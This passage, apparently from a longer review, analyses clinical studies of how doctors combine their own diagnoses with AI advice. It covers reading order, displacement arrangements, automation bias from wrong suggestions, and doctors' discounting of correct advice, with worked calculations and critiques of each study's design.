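The trial did not show which order was better overall. The estimated advantage of the AI-first order was 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of human-first to 7.6 points in favor of AI-first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily miss a smaller but useful one.

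AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher than human-first physicians on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient's care (p = 0.026). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the researchers used a simple test that did not account for each physician contributing about four cases, and a physician who did well on one case probably did well on others. In the human-first group, scores on the same parts rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

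The physician's answers also anchored the model, which would not happen with a fixed image-reading program. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyze each case independently before considering those answers. They compared the analyses that were meant to be independent in 58 cases, half from each group. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list in 48% of cases when the model had received them, compared with 3% when it had not.

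Judging first can therefore protect the doctor's independence but leave the model's answer dependent on the doctor's. A model that repeats the doctor's ideas has less to add, which may be one reason the human-first group did no better. Its agreement is also weak evidence that the doctor is right. Hospitals could avoid this by giving the model only the case and hiding its answer until the doctor has recorded a judgment. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so their trial is more a comparison of two ways of using a chatbot than a test of how order affects doctors.

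### Keeping the doctor and the machine apart

In *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), Cabitza and colleagues consider an arrangement they call "displacement", in which the doctor never sees the machine's answer. If the doctor's judgment matches the machine's, it becomes final. If they differ, a second doctor judges the case without seeing either opinion, and the majority wins. On a yes-or-no question, the second doctor's answer therefore decides the case.

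Displacement resembles the use of AI as a second reader in breast screening, except that an arbiter in screening usually sees the earlier opinions. It prevents doctors from anchoring on the machine's answer. It also prevents them from anchoring on their own, because nobody has to reconsider an answer they gave.

Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement by repeatedly drawing recorded answers at random from four earlier studies, rather than testing it with doctors working together. Two of these studies were the ECG experiment and the knee MRI experiment, the latter with 14 radiologists instead of 12. In the other two, 16 orthopedists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessed endoscopy videos.

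| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Machine alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement had the highest accuracy in three of the studies, although its one-point lead over human-first reading of X-rays was not significant. The exception was the ECG study, where displacement was less accurate than even the machine alone.

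The formulas in the paper help to explain these results. If the doctors and the machine make independent errors, the expected accuracy of displacement is

$$HA + [H(1-A) + (1-H)A] \times H$$

where H is a doctor's accuracy and A is the machine's. This is the formula for human-first accuracy with one change. In the human-first order, the last factor is the share of disagreements that the original doctor settles correctly, while here it is the accuracy of a fresh doctor. Displacement is therefore better if a fresh doctor is more likely to be right about a disputed case than the original doctor is after seeing the advice.

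The human-first formula gave an accuracy of 76% for the invented doctor, who was right in 70% of cases and had a machine that was right in 80%. If a fresh doctor of equal skill settled the disagreements instead, accuracy would be 83%.

The ECG readers were right only 54% of the time, so another reader was not much better than a coin toss at settling a dispute. For them the formula gives 64%, close to the simulated 63%. More generally, following the machine every time beats displacement if the machine is more accurate than

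$$\frac{H^2}{H^2 + (1-H)^2}$$

For doctors who are right 70% of the time, this threshold is about 84%.

If the same cases are hard for everyone, the other doctor will often make the same mistake, so assuming independent errors makes displacement look better than it is. In the endoscopy study, for example, Cabitza and colleagues predicted an accuracy of 89%, but the simulation gave 85%.

The gains also come partly from adding a doctor. If knee radiologists are 76% accurate and make independent errors, a majority vote of three would be right about 85% of the time without any machine, compared with 87% for displacement. The machine mainly saves work. Displacement would need about 1.3 doctor readings per scan, because the doctor and machine disagreed on 32% of scans, while the majority vote would need about 2.4 even if the third doctor read only disputed scans.

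Cabitza and colleagues report a margin of error of one percentage point or less for displacement. They calculated it from the number of random draws, which a computer can increase indefinitely, so it does not reflect the uncertainty from having only 18 X-rays or 14 radiologists.

Their estimate for the AI-first order is less convincing. It assumes that doctors who see the advice first will be at least as accurate as the machine, since they could copy it. But people do not always copy a more accurate machine. In Fogliato's study, readers who saw the AI's answer first were 91% accurate, while the AI was 94% accurate.

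The rule for combining separate opinions also matters. *Validating Kasparov's Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis* (Papale, Lopiano and colleagues, 2025) simulated several rules using 16 radiologists' answers to 18 X-rays and a simulated AI that was 89% accurate. A simple majority was right 82% of the time, worse than the AI alone. The best rules, which gave priority to more accurate or more confident readers, reached 91–92%. However, the accuracy scores came from the same study, so a rule could favor readers who happened to do well on those X-rays. Hospitals would have to measure accuracy on earlier cases, and the advantage would probably shrink.

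### Choosing an order

If seeing the advice first makes doctors follow the machine more often, the benefit depends on how often the machine is right when they disagree. Suppose it leads a doctor to follow the machine in 20 more of every 100 disagreements, without changing the doctor's ability to tell good advice from bad. In the earlier calculation, a machine that is 80% accurate was right in 63% of its disagreements with a doctor who is 70% accurate, so the change would correct about 13 errors and create about 7. With a doctor who is 90% accurate, the machine was right in only 31% of disagreements, so the change would correct about 6 errors and create about 14.

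This reasoning fits some of the experimental results. By the same calculation, the machine would have been right in about 74% of its disagreements with the ECG novices, who had the most to gain from following it. It would have been right in close to 50% of its disagreements with the knee radiologists, and without explanations the order made almost no difference to them. The reasoning fits the ECG experts less well. The machine would have been right in about 55% of its disagreements with them, and copying its every answer would have made them only 70% accurate, but they achieved 82%. Either seeing the advice first helped them judge when to trust it, or the AI-first group had better readers.

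That ability can matter more than how often doctors follow the machine overall. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* found that physicians showed more of it when they judged first, so a hospital can't choose an order from accuracy figures alone. A trial with its own doctors would be more informative if each doctor worked in both orders on similar cases.

Speed and patients' trust may also affect the choice. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imagined consultations were wary of diagnostic AI, but not if physicians looked at its output only after making their own assessment. They saw this order as a safeguard against wrong advice. Their willingness to follow the physician's recommendation varied less.

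The more accurate reading order may not be the better one, because some errors do more harm than others. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a needless recall, AI-first reading can be worthwhile when it leads radiologists to act on more warnings, even if most of those warnings are wrong. But suppose it also leads them to drop their suspicions about ten women because the machine marked nothing, and the machine is right about eight of them. Eight women avoid a needless recall, but two cancers go undetected, which is as bad as 20 needless recalls. Dropping those suspicions therefore does more harm than good, although most of the decisions were right.

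In screening, it may therefore be best to use the machine to add suspicions but not to remove them. Radiologists could read each mammogram unaided, then see only the machine's warnings. They might be slow to act on those warnings, as the veterinary radiologists were with the flags, so a different reader could review them. The screening program in which senior readers looked again at women whom the AI tool had flagged but the first readers had cleared already works in much this way.

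## Giving way to wrong advice

Whichever order a hospital chooses, the machine will sometimes be wrong and some doctors will follow it. The problem is older than modern AI. Trainee doctors do much worse at reading an ECG when software has attached a wrong diagnosis to it, and trainees outside cardiology lose more accuracy than cardiology trainees. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that software had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. The anti-clotting drugs can cause serious bleeding.

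A doctor who accepts a wrong label might have made the same mistake without it. To find out how much harm wrong advice does, researchers need to know how often the doctors would have been wrong on their own, and several of the best-known experiments did not measure this.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated AI. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Category 1 means a normal mammogram, 2 a harmless finding, 3 a probably harmless finding that needs an early follow-up, 4 a finding suspicious enough for a biopsy, and 5 a finding that is very likely cancer. The category helps determine what happens next, though it is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023)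 explains. A radiologist who changes a rating from 2 to 4 may send a healthy woman for a biopsy, while the opposite change may send home a woman with cancer.

The simulated AI suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* is the source for their average experience with mammography.

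| Radiologists | Number | Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that overstated the danger. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias in those cases, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for the most experienced. They also had little confidence in their own assessments, giving them a median rating of 2 out of 10, compared with 9 out of 10 for the AI's accuracy.

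These percentages also give some indication of whether the radiologists could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The inexperienced group chose the suggested category in 79.7% of cases when it was right. When it was wrong, they chose the correct category in 19.8% of cases, so they followed the suggestion in at most 80.2%. They may therefore have followed right and wrong suggestions equally often. The most experienced group chose the suggested category in 82.3% of cases when it was right and at most 54.5% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, although the group included only five radiologists.

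The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists is the difference between their accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones, so it may include a gain from right suggestions as well as a loss from wrong ones. The size of each effect is unknown because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge. If these radiologists would have been right 70% of the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 points and right ones raised it by about 10. If they would have been right only 50% of the time, each effect was about 30 points. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder or easier to rate than the others.

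### Errors the doctors would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 spoken consultations with a language model that played patients with deliberately difficult cases. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, a separate AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, which served as the control group, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctor anything, so the researchers also knew what it would have suggested in those cases.

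The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where the doctor could see it, and the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of these (57%). That figure alone would overstate automation bias, because doctors also made the same mistake in 19 of the 47 consultations (40%) where the suggestion was wrong but hidden from them. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 shared errors would have happened anyway, so about eight could be attributed to the assistant.

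After allowing for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimated that seeing a wrong suggestion raised the rate of shared errors by 17 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 37, so the trial is compatible with either no effect or a very large one.

Doctors and the assistant often made the same mistake independently, which is not surprising because they were dealing with the same misleading symptoms. The assistant also had only what was said to go on, and the doctor chose the questions. A doctor who suspects the wrong disease will ask about it, which may lead the assistant to suggest it too.

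In the published counts, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 61 of 120 consultations without visible advice and in 79 of 140 with it. Subtracting the cases where the diagnosis matched a correct suggestion from the assistant leaves those where only the doctor was right.

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, doctor right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
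| Assistant wrong, doctor made the same error | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Assistant wrong, doctor right | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| All consultations, doctor right | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

When the suggestion was visible, doctors were right about 18 percentage points more often if it was right and about 18 points less often if it was wrong. When it was wrong, the share who made a different mistake hardly changed (30% and 31%), so the extra errors that matched the suggestion seem to have replaced correct diagnoses. These are raw counts from a few dozen consultations, and the same doctors and cases appear repeatedly, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little. Still, the counts suggest that doctors moved toward right and wrong suggestions about equally. They gained overall because more of the suggestions were right than wrong.

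The gain was clearer when doctors could list up to three diagnoses. The correct one appeared in an estimated 75% of lists with the assistant and 62% without it. The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where this figure rose by 44 points, and to do some harm in the easiest quarter, where it fell by 8. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how well doctors had done without the assistant, using an average of only three of those consultations per case. Some cases will have counted as easy because those few doctors happened to do well, and other doctors would tend to do worse on them with or without AI, so part of the pattern is probably an artifact. At least one of the researchers also works for Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

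### Comparing readers with themselves

Another way to get a baseline is to ask people for their judgment before they see the advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. Each participant judged whether three examinations of the arm, hand or fingers, drawn at random from a set of 21, showed anything abnormal. They then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced a real AI model, and finally the model's yes-or-no answer with its confidence as a percentage.

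The model had done well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations (57%). It gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3% confidence.

| Readers | AI's answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified | Right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

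Students lost more accuracy than qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong. They also reported changing their minds more often overall, after 33% of the AI's answers compared with 19% for qualified radiographers.

Both groups began with higher accuracy on the examinations that the AI got wrong (first accuracy column), so the AI tended to fail where people found the task easier. Qualified radiographers ended with nearly equal accuracy after right and wrong advice (65% and 64%), but their accuracy had risen with right advice and fallen with wrong advice. If Rainey and colleagues had recorded only the final answers, as Dratsch and colleagues did, the advice would have seemed to have no influence.

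The figures are rough. Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement with correct advice but no significant fall with wrong advice, and the last row is based on only 39 final answers. The first judgments were about single images and the final ones about whole examinations, so part of each change may come from seeing more views of the same bone. Many participants also looked at the X-rays on their phones.

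*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of skin lesions that used simulated AI, found a larger loss. Fifty general practitioners gave a diagnosis and a management plan before and after seeing the AI's advice. Wrong advice reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and correct plans by 29. Correct advice on everyday cases raised correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%. Wrong advice also made the doctors slightly more confident, by 5.7 points, so their confidence would not have revealed the errors.

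### Mistakes in a language model's reasoning

When a machine assigns the wrong category to a mammogram, the doctor has little to check it against except the image. Language models explain their suggestions, which could make mistakes easier to notice or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, while the rest received recommendations without errors.

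Physicians who received the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Both differences were highly significant.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with good advice, the group given flawed advice was right in about 62% of the cases with errors. That is 29 points below the other group, but still a majority. Dratsch's radiologists were right much less often when the advice was wrong. The physicians had other resources and a written argument to examine, and they did not have to use the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The errors cannot have misled those who didn't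 consult it, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger than the average.

Like Dratsch's experiment, this trial had no unaided group. The control group received good advice, so the 29-point difference combines the loss of that advice's benefit with any harm from the errors. Everyone had taken the training, so the trial shows that trained physicians can still go wrong, but not whether the training helped.

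Language models also give harmful advice in ordinary care, though less often. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports an evaluation of nearly 1,500 responses that a model gave to clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, and that 37 of these raised major concerns. The clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in 48. Some of those who followed it may have intended to do the same thing anyway, since doctors' judgments in the Spanish trial often matched wrong suggestions that they could not see.

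### When patients' outcomes contradict the machine

Doctors in most of these experiments never learned which advice was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave its participants a chance to find out. Across two online experiments, 223 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The instructions said that an AI had classified each patient as either highly sensitive to a new drug or not very sensitive to it. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both kinds of patient had the same chance of recovery.

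| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

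The drug worked in the first experiment, so withholding it did harm. Each physician gave it to about ten fewer patients in the "low sensitivity" group, and about five fewer recovered as a result. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, but physicians gave it to most of the "high sensitivity" patients and rated it as fairly effective for both groups. Vinas and colleagues also found that, in the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes toward AI nor how reliable they thought this one was predicted how often they gave the drug.

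A physician would have had difficulty proving the labels wrong. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the difference between the two recovery rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. Someone who expected the labels to make a moderate difference could reasonably still believe that after seeing these outcomes. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been sensible for physicians who knew nothing else about the disease or the drug.

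The belief that a useless drug worked is harder to defend. A typical physician in the second experiment treated about 34 patients and left 26 untreated, and similar shares of each group recovered. The margin of error on the difference in recovery rates is about 23 percentage points, but the average effectiveness rating was 57 out of 100. Physicians may have paid attention only to the patients they had treated. Their ratings for the "high sensitivity" group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered.

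It is also unclear how much of this is due to AI. No group saw patients without labels or with labels from a doctor. In an earlier version by the same researchers, labels not attributed to an AI swayed ordinary internet users in much the same way. Even without AI, people overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. The labels explain the roughly 20-point difference between the two ratings, but they may not explain why both were so far above zero.

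### Errors that outlast the advice

Wrong advice might continue to affect people after the machine is gone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied this with students and online volunteers, not doctors. Participants judged whether simulated tissue samples made of dark and light cells showed a disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the others the colors were reversed.

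A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. In the second of three experiments, participants with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, compared with 6% for an unaided group. After the AI was switched off, the participants who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the unaided group. They also tended to repeat the AI's mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the classification rule gave no answer.

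The third experiment reversed the order for half of the participants. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples with its advice and 33% after it was removed. Those who started alone misclassified 7%, then 37% once the AI began to advise them. Practice without the AI therefore gave no visible protection against wrong advice, even though about 81% of participants in this experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

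Participants may have learned a new rule from the AI, or they may have become used to glancing at its label and needed time to start looking closely again. Vicente and Matute consider both explanations. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so some may have taken the AI's answers as corrections. Doctors have more knowledge to fall back on, but they often wait a long time to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes never find out.

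Routine use of AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward. This looks more like a loss of skill or attention than an error taken from the AI. Because the study is a before-and-after comparison, a change in the patients could account for some of the fall.

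### How harm can coexist with better results

The Swedish MASAI trial seems to contradict these findings, because AI support raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% without lowering specificity. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 instead of 1.76), though that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

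However, the trial measured a net effect. With AI support, radiologists found about seven more of every 100 cancers. They may have found seven they would otherwise have missed and lost none, or found 15 and lost eight because the software gave those women a low score. Each woman had only one kind of reading, so nobody can say which cancers the other kind would have caught. The software's score also determined whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram, which reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial therefore compared two ways of running a screening program, and its result provides little evidence about how often a radiologist gave way to a wrong score.

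The ear disease experiment recorded diagnoses before and after the advice, so gains and losses can be counted separately. In 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that the AI's answer differed from the clinician's original diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis that matched the AI's answer. Giving way to wrong advice therefore accounts for at most 13 of the newly wrong diagnoses, far fewer than the 384 corrections.

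Whether advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. If right advice raises accuracy by *g* points, wrong advice lowers it by *h* points, and a share *w* of the advice is wrong, then

$$\text{Net change} = (1-w)\,g - w\,h$$

and the advice does more good than harm as long as

$$w < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

The experiments with a baseline give rough values for this threshold:

| Readers | Gain with right advice | Loss with wrong advice | Threshold | Advice actually wrong |
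|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student radiographers | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% | 43% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 | 4.3 | 77% | 43% |
| Family doctors, first diagnosis | 17.6 | 18.0 | 49% | 38% |

Even a poor machine can raise average accuracy if people do the task badly on their own. In the pilot study of skin lesions, where wrong advice did more damage, the threshold for everyday cases was about 35%. These figures weight all errors equally, although a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

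Dratsch's experiment did not test radiologists without AI, so it cannot show how often the AI must be wrong before deferring to it does more harm than good. The harm does depend on the AI's error rate. If the experiment's percentages describe the 40 mammograms after the first ten, inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall. Had the AI been wrong in only 2% of cases and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would have been right about 78% of the time.

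### What planted errors do to an experiment

Researchers plant errors because real ones are rare. If an AI system were wrong about 2% of mammograms, a radiologist would have to read 600 to encounter 12 errors. Missed cancers are rarer still. About eight in every 1,000 women in the Swedish trial had cancer. At that rate, if a system missed one cancer in ten, a radiologist would have to read about 15,000 mammograms to encounter 12 missed cancers, which is more than any volunteer will read for an experiment.

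But frequent errors may change how people behave. After only three examinations, the radiographers' average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified readers, though nobody had told them the right answers. A doctor whose system is almost always right has less reason to become suspicious. Each piece of wrong advice could then do more damage, so researchers can't estimate the harm in a clinic just by multiplying the loss from an experiment by the clinic's lower error rate.

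Reliance on the AI does not always fall, though. Vicente and Matute's participants repeated more of the AI's errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, although its advice was wrong on about a sixth of the samples. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's experiment may have offset some of the suspicion that the later errors caused.

The choice of cases matters as much as the number of errors, because wrong advice can only take away a correct diagnosis that the doctor would have reached alone. In the Spanish trial, doctors who could not see the assistant's suggestion were right in 64% of consultations when the suggestion was right and in only 30% when it was wrong. The assistant's real errors fell mostly on cases that were hard for doctors too, so seeing its wrong advice could lower their accuracy in those consultations by at most 30 percentage points.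 An experimenter who attaches a wrong suggestion to an easy case makes a much larger drop possible, although the mistake should also be easier to spot.

The radiography study showed that real errors do not always fall on hard cases, so planted errors do not necessarily exaggerate the danger. In Taib's eye-tracking experiment, readers working without the AI could find most of the cancers that a commercial system had missed, but they missed many of them when they used it. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with design limitations and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

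A better experiment would show each case to some doctors with right advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. It would also keep wrong advice rare and recruit more doctors to get enough responses to it. Dratsch's 27 radiologists gave 324 ratings in response to wrong suggestions. If each radiologist saw only one wrong suggestion among 50 mammograms, an error rate of 2%, the study would need 324 radiologists to collect as many ratings.

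## Rejecting correct advice

Doctors who resist wrong advice may also resist correct advice, so a mistake that the machine caught may still reach the patient. Psychologists observed people resisting each other's advice long before AI systems gave medical opinions. They call this advice discounting, which means giving an adviser's opinion less weight than one's own even when the adviser's is just as good.

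### Why people discount advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, along with their own estimate and another student's, and gave a final answer. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, but on average they moved only 27% of the way toward the other estimate. The advice came at random from the answers of similar students, so it was probably about as accurate as their own estimates, and moving about halfway would have been sensible. Medical experiments seldom have such a clear benchmark, because the doctor and the machine usually differ in accuracy.

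One explanation, already proposed in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A radiologist who has decided that a shadow is a blood vessel remembers what made it look like one. A program that reports only a score gives the radiologist no reasons to weigh against that memory. People who know more also have more reasons for their view, which would explain why Yaniv's more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more. Participants also gave less weight to advice that was far from their own estimate. This is a problem for someone who has made a large mistake, because good advice will be far from their estimate.

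Another explanation is the self-anchoring described earlier, in which people commit to an answer and then adjust it too little. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* raises problems for both explanations. People discount advice even if they receive it before they see the task, when they have no first answer to anchor on. They also discount it in unfamiliar situations, where they have hardly more evidence for their own view than for the adviser's. The paper points instead to people's confidence in themselves and their trust in the adviser. Neither of the earlier explanations is therefore complete, but either could still be part of the cause, and Pálfi and colleagues note that the two can operate together.

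Cabitza's group cites Bonaccio and Dalal's (2006) review of research on advice, *Advice taking and decision-making*, for the term "egocentric advice discounting". Some discounting is reasonable. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* argues that our own senses are usually reliable, while other people have their own interests and may mislead us, so it makes sense to favor an existing belief unless the adviser has earned trust or offers a good argument. A doctor who does not know how well a program performs on local patients has a similar reason for caution. That caution may last too long, since Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

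### Six simulations

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza and colleagues pool six human-first experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. Forty took part in the knee MRI, spinal X-ray and ECG experiments described earlier, and the other 274 in three endoscopy studies on possible bleeding in the bowel, inflammation of the small bowel and the severity of ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. When the machine disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer in 72% of cases and changed to the machine's in 28%.

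The table gives the two bias scores for each study, with 95% confidence intervals. A score of zero means that doctors gave up half of their correct judgments when the advice was wrong, or kept half of their wrong judgments when the advice was correct. The last two columns convert the scores into approximate percentages.

| Study | Deference | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | Right judgments given up | Wrong judgments kept |
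|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 13% | −2.10 (−3.10 to −1.10) | 1.80 (1.20 to 2.40) | 11% | 86% |
| Spinal X-ray | 44% | −2.00 (−3.00 to −1.00) | −1.30 (−2.30 to −0.30) | 12% | 21% |
| ECG | 32% | −1.50 (−2.60 to −0.40) | 0.20 (−0.50 to 0.90) | 18% | 55% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 30% | −1.60 (−2.10 to −1.10) | 0.40 (−0.20 to 1.00) | 17% | 60% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 26% | −1.70 (−2.20 to −1.20) | 0.70 (0.10 to 1.30) | 15% | 67% |
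| Endoscopy, colitis | 27% | −1.20 (−1.70 to −0.70) | 0.80 (0.20 to 1.40) | 23% | 69% |
| Pooled | 28% | −1.50 (−1.70 to −1.30) | 0.70 (0.50 to 0.90) | 18% | 67% |

The paper's text gives a second pair of pooled scores, −1.83 for automation bias and 0.56 for self-anchoring. These correspond to about 14% and 64%, so the discrepancy barely affects the overall result. The paper also gives two figures for the gain in accuracy, 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results.

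Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse (keeping a wrong judgment after right advice) is more common and more consequential than misuse (giving up a right judgment for wrong advice). A rough calculation supports the claim that disuse is more common. Suppose doctors are right in 77% of cases, the machine is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only the doctor will be right in 154, and only the machine will be right in 184. At the pooled rates in the table, doctors give up 28 right judgments and keep 123 wrong ones. They also correct 61 errors, for a net gain of 3.3 percentage points in accuracy, close to the larger of the paper's two figures.

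Despite this imbalance, yielding more often would not necessarily have helped these doctors. When they kept their own answers, they left 123 errors uncorrected, but they also kept 126 correct answers that the machine's advice would have made wrong. If they had copied the machine in every disagreement, they would have made 154 errors in those cases instead of 151. To improve much, they needed to choose better which advice to accept. The experiments also do not show that disuse harms patients more, because they count wrong answers and not the resulting harm.

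### What the pooled figures can support

Cabitza's group simulated the AI, so the researchers decided how often it was wrong and could give different doctors the same mistakes. The experiments are good evidence that doctors often stick with a wrong answer when correct advice contradicts it, but weaker evidence of how often this happens with a real product, which may make errors on different cases and have a track record that doctors know.

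The studies' results also differ. The radiologists kept roughly six out of seven wrong judgments about knees, while the orthopedists corrected about four out of five wrong judgments about spines. Accuracy rose by about 9 points among the orthopedists and by only 1 point among the radiologists, although the orthopedists' machine was less accurate on average than they were. The orthopedists' result comes from seven people and 12 X-ray images, so the true difference may be smaller.

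The usual way to average such different results is a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study. Applied to the six self-anchoring scores in the table, it gives an average of about 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.2. This interval includes zero and is much wider than either interval in the paper. It is probably still too narrow, because the margins of error for the individual scores do not account for the same doctor making many of the decisions.

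Cabitza and colleagues argue that the variety of tasks and participants makes their findings more realistic. Evidence from several specialties does help, but when one specialty shows strong self-anchoring and another shows the opposite, their average is a poor prediction for a third. The evidence on automation bias is more consistent, since doctors in all six studies kept most of their correct judgments after wrong advice.

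### Barrett's esophagus

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examined similar decisions with a real AI system in Barrett's esophagus, a condition in which the lining of the lower esophagus changes and can develop into cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists from 12 centers judged whether each of 96 videos showed cancer or a precancerous change. They assessed every video with and without the AI, which laid a heat map over suspicious areas.

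Roser and colleagues report that endoscopists disregarded correct AI suggestions in 16% of all cases. This figure understates their resistance, because in most of the other cases the endoscopist had been right without help. The published counts, which allow a closer comparison, cover 1,034 pairs of judgments, about half of the total, presumably those in which the unaided judgment came first.
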